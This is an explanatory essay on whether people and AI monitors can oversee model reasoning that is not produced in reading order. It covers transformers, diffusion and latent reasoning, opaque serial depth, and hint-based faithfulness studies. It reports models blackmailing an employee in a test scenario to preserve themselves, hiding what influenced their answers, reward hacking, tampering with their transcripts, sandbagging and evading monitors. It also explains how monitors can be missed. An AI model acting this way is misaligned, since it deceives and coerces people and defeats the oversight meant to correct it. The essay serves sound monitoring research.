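# Can humans oversee AI reasoning that is not produced in reading order?

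## How language models write, and three meanings of order

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer a question or take an action, and the companies that run them check it for signs of misbehaviour, mostly with the help of other AI models. People who check this reasoning tend to assume that the model wrote the text in the order it appears on the page, and that each step led to the next. Most systems in use do write in that order, because their design allows no other. But writing in order does not guarantee that each step led to the next, and some newer systems do not write in order.

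### From text to vectors and back

Nearly all leading language models share one network design, the transformer. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out a complete text-generating version, training included, in under fifty lines of pseudocode. Text enters it as a sequence of *tokens*: common fragments of words such as "ing" or "pre", short words such as "is", and single characters for whatever is rarer. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. In the basic version it adds a second vector for the token's position, since without one the network would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The token $x_t$ at position $t$ therefore starts out as

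$$e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t],$$

where $W_e$ is the table of token vectors and $W_p$ the table of position vectors. Training sets the numbers in both.

These vectors then go through a stack of *layers*, and each layer changes the vector at every position in two ways. The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions. From the vector at position $t$ the layer computes a query $q_t$, and from the vector at each position $s$ it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. It then mixes the values into position $t$ with the weights

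$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position by itself, without reference to the others.

The vectors that pass from layer to layer are the model's *hidden vectors*. Anyone who runs the model can save them, so they are hidden only in the sense that they are not text and can't be read like a sentence. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from tokens to probabilities is a *forward pass*. An *intermediate state* is anything a system passes from one stage of its computation to the next. A transformer has at least two kinds: hidden vectors between layers, and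 tokens between forward passes.

### One token at a time

A forward pass yields probabilities and no text. To get text, a program draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Suppose the sequence so far ends in "4 × 6 =". The pass puts most of the probability on "24", the program draws "24", and the next pass starts from "4 × 6 = 24". This goes on until the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. A model that works this way is *autoregressive*. It treats the probability of a whole text as a product,

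$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots,$$

in which each factor depends only on what stands to the left. The procedure has no step for deletion. Had the program drawn "26", the "26" would stay where it is, and the model could at best write a correction further on.

During generation, a later token cannot influence an earlier one because it does not exist yet. During training, however, the whole text is present from the start, and a model could predict each token by copying it from the next position. Designers therefore build a *causal mask* into attention. For every position $s$ to the right of $t$, the layer replaces the score $q_t \cdot k_s$ with minus infinity. This makes the weight $\alpha_s$ zero, so what the network computes at positions 1 to $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. The mask also applies during generation, so the hidden vectors over "4 × 6 =" stay the same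 however the text continues.

Some transformers don't use the mask. BERT, an early model that fills in blanks in a finished text, lets each position draw on all the positions before and after it.

Information from earlier text can reach a later token through the written tokens themselves or through attention to the hidden vectors over that text, which may hold results that the model never wrote down. Attention can pass results only to higher layers. A result computed at layer 30 over one token is available to the layers above 30 at later positions, but only a written token can carry it back to layer 1 for another full run through the stack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI companies, bases its case for trusting transcripts on this limit.

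### Chains of thought and their monitors

The same limit is a good reason for a model to write down its working. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a long problem may need more consecutive steps than those layers allow. The model can write a partial result, which the next passes take as input. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down intermediate results in a hard calculation. The reasoning text that a model writes before or while it acts or answers is its *chain of thought*. Researchers first got this text by asking ordinary models to reason step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length before every answer.

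A *monitor* is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads a system's reasoning, actions or internal states to detect misbehaviour. In the account that Korbak and colleagues give, an automated monitor reads the chain of thought together with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious; the flag can lead to a blocked response, a safer substitute or a closer review. Chains of thought are not the only material. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. (An agent, here, is a model that works through a task by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

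There is far too much text for people to read, so they mostly step in after automated checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring, from the bottom up: activation probes (small classifiers that work on hidden vectors), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and human response. Besides live monitoring, UK AISI counts audits before a model's release and investigations after an incident as oversight. An investigator may well read a whole transcript from top to bottom, and the order of the lines matters most in this work because the task is to find out what led to what.

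In an invented example, an agent's transcript contains the line "the tests keep failing", then "I could change the test file instead", and then a command that changes the test file. Almost any reader will conclude that the failures prompted the idea and that the idea prompted the command. To reach that conclusion, the reader first infers from the order of the lines on the page that the model wrote them in that order, and then infers from the order of writing that the earlier lines influenced the later ones.

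### Reading order, production order and causal order

*Reading order* is the order in which text appears on the page. *Production order* is the order in which the parts of the text were generated or fixed. *Causal order* describes which parts of the reasoning affected which others, and which affected the answer.

A small sum is enough to pull them apart. Four boxes hold six pens each, and three more pens lie loose; how many pens are there? An autoregressive model writes:

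> 4 × 6 = 24.
> 24 + 3 = 27.
> The answer is 27.

Reading order and production order are the same because the procedure can only append tokens. The causal order is still unknown, because two different processes could have produced the same transcript. The model may have done the sum as written, using the "24" in the first line as input for the second. But the problem is easy, so the passes over the question may already have produced 27 in the hidden vectors before the model wrote anything. The three lines would then be *post-hoc rationalisation*, reasoning text produced to fit an answer that was already settled.

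With three lines, each line could influence the other two, giving six possible one-way influences. The autoregressive design rules out the three that run upwards. Each of the three that run downwards may be present or absent, so the same text is compatible with eight causal patterns. This count excludes the influence of the question, which reaches every line directly.

The rule that later text cannot influence earlier text applies only to tokens, not to the ideas they express. The "27" written in the last line cannot have influenced the first line, but if the network had already computed 27 while processing the question, that result could have.

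One way to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer is to change "24" to "25" in the first line and let the model continue from there. If it now arrives at 28, the written figure mattered. If it still arrives at 27, the model probably got the answer some other way, though it may also have corrected the planted error without writing the correction down. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of perturbation among the ways to measure whether a chain of thought has any causal relevance. It requires extra runs of the model, but it provides evidence that rereading the text cannot.

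Production order is still useful, mainly for ruling out explanations. Suppose an agent writes a password at line 40 of its transcript and first opens the file containing that password at line 60. The agent can't have got the password from that reading of the file. An investigator can conclude this without a theory of what happens in the hidden vectors, provided the lines were produced in the order shown.

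### Four departures from writing in order

That proviso still holds for most frontier systems, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes as autoregressive models that reason in natural language. The exceptions fall into four groups.

| Departure | What the system writes | What it keeps | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches | Several lines of reasoning at once, each from left to right | All branches, or only what a later stage selects or merges | Branches printed one below another, or only the merged result |
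| Overwritten drafts | Text that it later edits, deletes or replaces with a summary | The latest version, unless someone logs the earlier ones | A clean draft without its history |
| Text refined all at once | A whole block of guesses that change together over repeated steps | The current block, sometimes with vectors; at the end, the last block | Finished prose that looks as if it ran from left to right |
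| Reasoning in vectors | Nothing, for the steps concerned | Vectors, for as long as the computation needs them | The surrounding text, often with no sign of a gap |

When a model reasons in parallel branches, a printed transcript preserves the order in which text was produced within each branch, but not between branches. If one branch multiplies the boxes while another handles the loose pens, the transcript has to put one above the other. That placement doesn't show when either branch was written or whether the two exchanged information.

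Overwriting damages the record differently, by erasing text that influenced other lines. If a system writes "4 × 6 = 26", uses the 26, and then replaces it with 24, the final text shows a correct equation. A reader can't tell that the 26 influenced later lines written while it was there.

Models that refine text all at once are called *diffusion language models*. They start from noise or blanks and improve a fixed-length block of token positions, the *canvas*, over repeated steps. Engels and colleagues point out that later tokens in the canvas can influence earlier ones, and that the model can revise a token along the way. In the pens example, all six influences between the lines become possible. The model could settle on "The answer is 27" early and fill in the working above it afterwards. "Production order" also needs a more careful definition here, because a token may first appear at one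 step and take its final value at another.

*Latent reasoning* replaces the text of the reasoning with vectors. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) examines one proposal in which the model skips sampling a token and feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input. The limit on information flow then no longer forces the model to put anything into words, because the vector carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. A milder design, *recurrent depth*, runs the same layers several times before each token. It leaves reading order and production order unchanged but allows more computation between tokens.

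Some designs fall in between. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses designs that sum the vectors of several sampled tokens and pass on the result, and others that extend the vocabulary with new tokens for reasoning. A log of the new tokens would look like a transcript, but a reader could follow their order and understand none of it, because the tokens have no established meaning from human writing.

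Real systems can combine several departures. DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model that Engels and colleagues studied, refines a canvas of tokens in steps, overwriting its earlier guesses and passing vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next. When it finishes a canvas, it adds it to the prompt and starts a new one, so it produces the canvases of a long text in reading order, but not necessarily the tokens within each canvas.

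## The argument for reading a transcript, premise by premise

An investigator who reads a transcript from top to bottom and trusts the result has accepted four premises:

1. Hard tasks take a long chain of consecutive steps, and that chain must pass through written text.
2. The text means what it appears to mean.
3. The text that the model used is the text that somebody kept.
4. Earlier text influenced later text, so reading forward follows the reasoning.

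In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued for only the first two premises, which together make up their "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. They didn't need to argue that text remains once written, or that it influences only what comes after it, because both are true of the autoregressive models they were writing about, which can only append tokens.

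Later work has mostly made the same assumptions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring. The chain of thought must be necessary for complex reasoning, readable, and true to the computation. The monitor must catch harm by reading it, and reading it must add something to watching the model's actions alone. None of the five conditions covers whether anyone kept the text as the model wrote it, or the order in which the model wrote it.

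### Long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might reason where people can see it. It needs to write out its reasoning to finish some tasks, and it tends to do so on others even when it doesn't need to. Visible reasoning has been useful because models that exploited flaws in their training, or obeyed instructions planted on a website, have often written that they were doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". Nobody knows how much of that success came from need and how much from tendency, but tendency is less reliable. A training penalty on long reasoning could weaken it, and so could a model's knowledge that someone is reading. The first premise therefore rests on the model's need to write its reasoning out.

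A transformer's limit on information flow forces a model to write something down when a task has more consecutive steps than its layers allow. Complexity theory gives some reason to think such tasks exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that a longer computation handles easily. One is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard formal model of acting under uncertainty.

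Brown-Cohen and colleagues also turned the limit into a number. The *opaque serial depth* of a system is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no state people can interpret. To calculate it, one draws the whole computation as a circuit, a diagram of gates in which each gate does one simple operation on at most two numbers. (Adding up 1,024 numbers therefore takes ten levels of pairwise additions.) One then marks the nodes that people can interpret, which in an ordinary model are the tokens, and looks for the longest path that avoids them:

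$$\text{depth} = \max_{u}\;\min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{length}(P).$$

Here $u$ runs over the interpretable nodes, $C$ over the circuits that compute $u$ from other interpretable nodes, and $P$ over the paths through $C$. Taking the minimum keeps a wasteful implementation from counting as deep. The circuits must also stay within a size limit, since otherwise a huge lookup table could replace the reasoning. Finding the true minimum is infeasible in practice, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound.

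Counting layers instead of gates makes the idea easier to see. Take a model with 50 layers.

| Design | Calculation | Layers between readable states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 50 | 50 |
| The same layers looped four times per token | 50 × 4 | 200 |
| Ten refinement steps with unreadable states between them | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Ten refinement steps that pass on only readable tokens | 50 | 50 |
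| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors | 50 × 1,000 | 50,000 |

The ordinary model's count stays at 50 layers however much it writes. Its total computation grows with every token, but a reader can see a new token after every 50 layers. Attention to earlier positions doesn't lengthen the path in this count, because a path that moves between positions still passes through only 50 layers.

Looped models of about this size exist. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

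For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give a rough conversion from layers to gates,

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 w\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17),$$

with $L$ layers, hidden vectors of length $w$ and a context of $S$ tokens. With 50 layers, $w = 4{,}096$ and $S = 131{,}072$, this comes to 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100. Doubling the context adds only 50. They found no open reasoning model above 17,000, whereas a thousand vector steps would take the toy model to 4.1 million. OpenAI's chief scientist has used the same kind of measure to answer worries about GPT-6 Astra, putting its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

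### What the depth figure leaves out

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much sequential reasoning a model could do out of sight, and the actual amount can be far lower. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, Sheffield and colleagues trace 12,200 units of depth to a normalisation routine that runs twice in each of 61 layers. Each run takes in just 16 numbers and uses nothing learned in training, so it could not contain a hidden plan. The researchers call the resulting score a flaw in their definition.

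Giving a model extra depth that it could use for reasoning doesn't always make the model harder to monitor either. Wang and colleagues took a smaller model from the Ouro family, told it to conceal a hint, and increased its number of loops from four to eight. They scored how much of the hint's influence a monitor could detect in the chain of thought. The score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, but stayed about the same on five of their eight tasks.

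The figure also depends heavily on which nodes one counts as interpretable. Some designs feed the model a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these mixtures as interpretable, because they are made of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's original training on text didn't include such mixtures. After 1,000 steps, the toy model has a depth of 50 on the first view and 50,000 on the second.

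Even the choice of gates changes the depth figure. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues used more permissive gates and calculated 1,954. Depth figures are comparable only when they come from the same method.

### Which tasks need the text

The first premise does not hold for a model that can do a dangerous task without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues concede that some harmful acts may take little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require text as models do more in their hidden vectors. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

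Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety argument in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. The first part is to show by testing that the model can't cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought. The second is to show that monitors would catch the reasoning that makes a catastrophe possible. The first part depends on the model's *no-CoT capability*, meaning how hard a task it can complete without writing any reasoning. This is hard to measure because a model barred from its usual reasoning space may reason inside the answer, which inflates the result, or may underperform on purpose.

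The best-known evidence for the argument from need comes from *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes a chain of thought that the model uses to work out its answer from one that merely rationalises an answer it already has. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The models answer multiple-choice science questions, sometimes with a hint that points to a wrong option. A simple hint names the option, while a complex one has to be worked out, for example "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

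Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When the hint was complex, the models chose the hinted option hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning. Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. Depending on the model, the rate of following simple hints without mentioning them was 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline. For complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points.

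This is encouraging, though Dhoot points out that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to. Models also differ in how much they need to write out. Most of the 11 had to write out a multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. According to Schulz, Emmons and colleagues could also eventually train a model to evade the monitor completely.

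Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a model can need its chain of thought and still omit from it something that shaped the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, they gave the small open model Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They singled out cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer immediately. In those cases, the chain of thought can't be rationalising a diagnosis that the model already had.

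They then removed one attribute at a time. If the model answers correctly at a rate $p_1$ with the attribute and $p_0$ without it, at least $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of its correct answers depend on that attribute. For example, if the rates were 50% and 40%, the share would be at least a fifth. The measured share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason.

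Bürger and colleagues tested whether the attribute influenced the answer only at the end, after the necessary reasoning was over. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and inserted the attribute only where the model settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, although it wasn't visible there.

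A biased diagnosis is very different from a plan to escape from a server, however. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model must devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to the thing being monitored, and they think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested that situation. This seems a fair reading of the two results. The argument from need therefore gives some reason to expect a transcript to reveal long deliberation, but little reason to expect it to reveal a bias spread thinly over reasoning about something else.

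### The text means what it appears to mean

The argument from need shows only that the text carries information the model uses. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating that information as an explanation. It compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. This person would write whatever helps in the next round, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

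Their mathematical example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten whenever it writes a number and subtracting ten whenever it reads one. It would still calculate the sequence correctly, but anyone who read its notes literally would be wrong about every number.

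Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use words this way. They think current models mostly don't, because training on a vast amount of human writing leaves them with a strong habit of using words as people do. That habit may weaken because developers now also train models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not directly encourage them to keep their reasoning readable.

Paraphrasing can test whether a model relies on the meaning a human would take from its reasoning. If a researcher rewords the reasoning without changing that meaning, and the model still performs as well, the model was probably relying on it. The results so far are mixed but not alarming. Sheffield and colleagues cite work in which rewording moderately degraded performance, partly because it removed hedging words. They also cite Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, where training a base model on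 paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original. The test can miss some hidden meanings. A paraphraser that doesn't change numbers would leave the shifted Catalan numbers intact, although a reader who checked the sums would see that something was wrong. The test might also miss a model that used a code only on rare, important occasions.

Schulz adds that a monitor doesn't need the text to be a full and honest explanation. Irrelevant or decorative reasoning does no harm, provided the model can't work through a dangerous plan without the monitor detecting it.

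### The text that was used is the text that was kept

Levy and colleagues write autoregressive generation as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. Each state contains all the earlier ones. Anyone who saves the prompt and the 2,000 tokens that followed it therefore has every one of the 2,000 texts the model worked from, without having logged anything along the way. Implementations do store some attention results to save time, but those hold nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the text.

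So the final transcript is a complete record of the textual states if nothing has been removed or changed. The premise can fail on this condition even for an ordinary model. Long-running agents often replace their earlier context with a summary, and a reader who gets only the latest context won't see what the summary left out. This doesn't raise opaque serial depth, because the model still read and wrote text throughout, whether or not anyone saved it. An agent with access to its own logs might also change them. Sheffield and colleagues mention that models involved in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were motivated to tamper with their transcripts.

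Outsiders rarely get to read the raw text. In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend that developers publish it, arguing that publication would create pressure to sanitise it. Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have access instead.

These are failures of record-keeping, and ordinary engineering can fix most of them. Developers can copy each token, as the model produces it, to a place the agent can't reach, and keep the original text whenever it is summarized. One copy of the token stream is enough for an autoregressive model, but a system that revises its text needs a log of every version, and someone has to decide in advance to keep one.

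### Earlier text influenced later text

Autoregression guarantees that any influence runs from earlier text to later text, but not that the earlier text influenced the answer. To conclude that it did, the reader relies on the further premise that the model couldn't have reached its answer without the text. If that is true, at least some of the text must have contributed to the answer.

It is harder to say which part of the text contributes to the answer, and how. Schulz cites an experiment in which models did better on a task when they could first write meaningless filler tokens. The extra positions let the network do more computation in parallel, regardless of which tokens filled them. The earlier text did help the model produce the later text, but an investigator would have learned nothing from reading it. In post-hoc rationalisation, too, the transcript doesn't show the reasoning that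 led to the answer.

The order still has some use in both cases. When an investigator changes a line and reruns the model, the order narrows down which later lines to check. It also rules out some explanations. For example, an agent can't have copied a password from a file it had not yet opened. If a system can rewrite line 40 after reaching line 60, investigators lose that inference too, unless someone has logged when each line changed.

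### What each departure breaks

| Departure | Long reasoning must pass through text | The text means what it appears to mean | The used text is the kept text | Reading forward follows the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches | Holds if the branches exchange only text; fails if they exchange vectors | As in an ordinary transcript | Fails if the system keeps only the selected or merged result | Holds within a branch; fails between branches |
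| Overwritten drafts | Holds | As in an ordinary transcript | Fails unless someone logs every version | Fails, because deleted text may have shaped what remains, and a late insertion can stand above older lines |
| Text refined all at once | Holds if only tokens pass between steps; fails if vectors pass too | Less certain, because half-finished blocks may look garbled | Fails unless someone saves the block at every step | Fails within a block; holds from one finished block to the next |
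| Reasoning in vectors | Fails; with looped layers, the hidden stretch grows with the number of loops | Doesn't apply to the vectors; any remaining text may be a poor guide | Fails for the vectors unless someone saves them; written tokens survive as usual | Holds for the direction between written tokens, but the steps between them are missing |

Opaque serial depth covers only the first of these columns. A diffusion model that passes only tokens from step to step has the same depth as an ordinary model, 50 in the toy count, but it breaks the last two premises. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such a model's first draft reads "The answer is 8" and its second reads "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, and a reader can see that the model changed its best guess, but not why. Sheffield and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which a design would count as shallow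 only if it produced a small number of tokens at a time. They left it out because they didn't expect the difference to matter much in practice.

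## Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability in ordinary transcripts

An ordinary autoregressive transcript is complete and in the order the model produced it, which gives an overseer the best conditions available. What people and monitors can learn from such a transcript is the baseline for judging other kinds of reasoning. Estimates of how much they can learn depend considerably on whether researchers measured faithfulness, legibility or monitorability.

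### Three properties that come apart

*Faithfulness* is how closely stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard wording, that faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Legibility* is how well a reader can understand the text. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer a stated property of the system's behaviour from what it reads. One has to name the property because a transcript might show plainly that an agent cheated on a test but give no sign that it favours some job applicants over others.

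Text can be legible but unfaithful. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee. The models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which is easy to understand and which most readers would take for the motive. But when the researchers removed such sentences and let the models write the rest again, the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence on that decision.

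Conversely, the program that adds ten to every Catalan number it writes produces notes that are faithful but illegible to anyone who doesn't know the code.

Text can also be unfaithful and still be useful to a monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without ever writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is strictly unfaithful because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can multiply two by two can still follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

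Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used an AI model to grade transcripts for legibility and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several frontier models scored high on both. A fluent post-hoc rationalisation could also score high, because a person could follow it to the answer even if the model got there another way. The researchers propose using the grades to measure how models write by default, alongside tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

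### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a clue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran an influential version in 2023. In one of their set-ups, which *BeHonest* (2024) later reused, the prompt includes worked examples in which the right answer is always option A. If the model then wrongly picks A and defends the choice without mentioning the pattern, its explanation omits a cause of its answer.

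*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a form of the test that is now common. Suppose a model answers B. The researchers add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and run the model again. If it still answers B, they discard the case because the hint had no visible effect. If it switches to D, an AI judge checks whether the new reasoning mentions the professor's opinion. The transcript counts as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

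Turpin and colleagues concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful, but they tested models that reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked for it. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason before answering would mention the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers far more cases, 10,506 in all, in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. It separates the thinking text from the answer that a user sees. Only the thinking text acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of the cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Both did in the remaining 32% or so, which means the thinking text acknowledged the hint in almost 88% of the cases. This differs greatly from Anthropic's figures, but the sets of models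 also differ, so the gap is not good evidence of a trend. A monitor restricted to the answers would have found no acknowledgement of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

Reasoning in the visible answer is not a good substitute for the thinking text either. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* reports that models aware of a monitor hid covert actions better when they reasoned in the visible answer.

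Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything to provoke it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers had each one grade its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed the fault. But it also did so in 40 of the other 56 questions, and a grader that flags steps this often would catch most real faults by chance.

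### Faithful without naming the hint

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many components at once, and a few sentences can't list every factor in it. An explanation may omit the professor and still describe real steps toward the answer.

They first reproduced the usual evidence of unfaithfulness. In three small models, an AI judge found that the reasoning accompanying at least 80% of the switched answers never mentioned the hint. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful transcripts. One test replaced the entire reasoning with three dots, which should leave the answer unchanged if the reasoning has no effect on it. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and for one model and one kind of hint it changed 60% of the time. Because the judge was inaccurate, with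 a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, they repeated these later analyses on transcripts that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

They also generated many transcripts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of $k$ would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and the small model Gemma 3 4B, the chance came close to 0.9 for 16 transcripts. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single transcripts are often incomplete. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If every transcript had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the rest, the chance for 16 would already be

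$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89,$$

and a monitor normally gets one transcript. For hints placed in metadata, or in black squares beside an option, extra transcripts made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint. But if the chance per transcript is close to zero for some hints, 16 attempts will barely raise it.

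Their causal evidence is better. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning written without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. Let $p$ be the probability of the hinted option. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the hinted option has a 10% probability when both the prompt and the reasoning come from the run without the hint. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the original prompt with the reasoning from the hinted run raises it from 10% to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points that can only have come through the text. In all three small models, the professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero on every task, even though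 the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The metadata hint, which gives away the answer, had a mostly direct effect, as one would expect from post-hoc rationalisation.

Macar and colleagues tracked the indirect effect sentence by sentence. They picked 40 questions on which a hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each one a transcript that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the transcript's first sentence, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole transcript and seldom jumped at any one sentence. The model was also less inclined to reconsider when given a hint, and the word "Wait", which often opens a correction, appeared 30% less often.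 They call this "nudged reasoning".

Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can carry the influence of a hint it never names, so the hint test alone can't show that the text has no effect on the answer. But an investigator who wants to know why the model chose D still won't find a line that mentions the hint. The patient's sex had the same kind of unstated influence on the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, even though the model needed the reasoning to reach them.

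### Scoring the monitor

Researchers can also measure how often a monitor's judgments are correct, without assessing whether the reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduces 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments.

| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change explains the model's behaviour |
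| Process | Choose a task with few valid solutions, such as a problem that only certain theorems can solve, and have experts list them | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Reliably measure something about the output, such as whether code cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheated in 100 runs and behaved honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the runs with cheating and clears 95 of the honest ones, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure when cheating is rare. If a model cheats once in 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

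Interventions need a correction because a model may have other reasons for doing what the hint suggests. If it picks the hinted option in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, the hint accounts for about (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50, or three fifths, of those choices in the hinted runs. It would be unfair to expect a monitor to find traces of the hint in the other two fifths.

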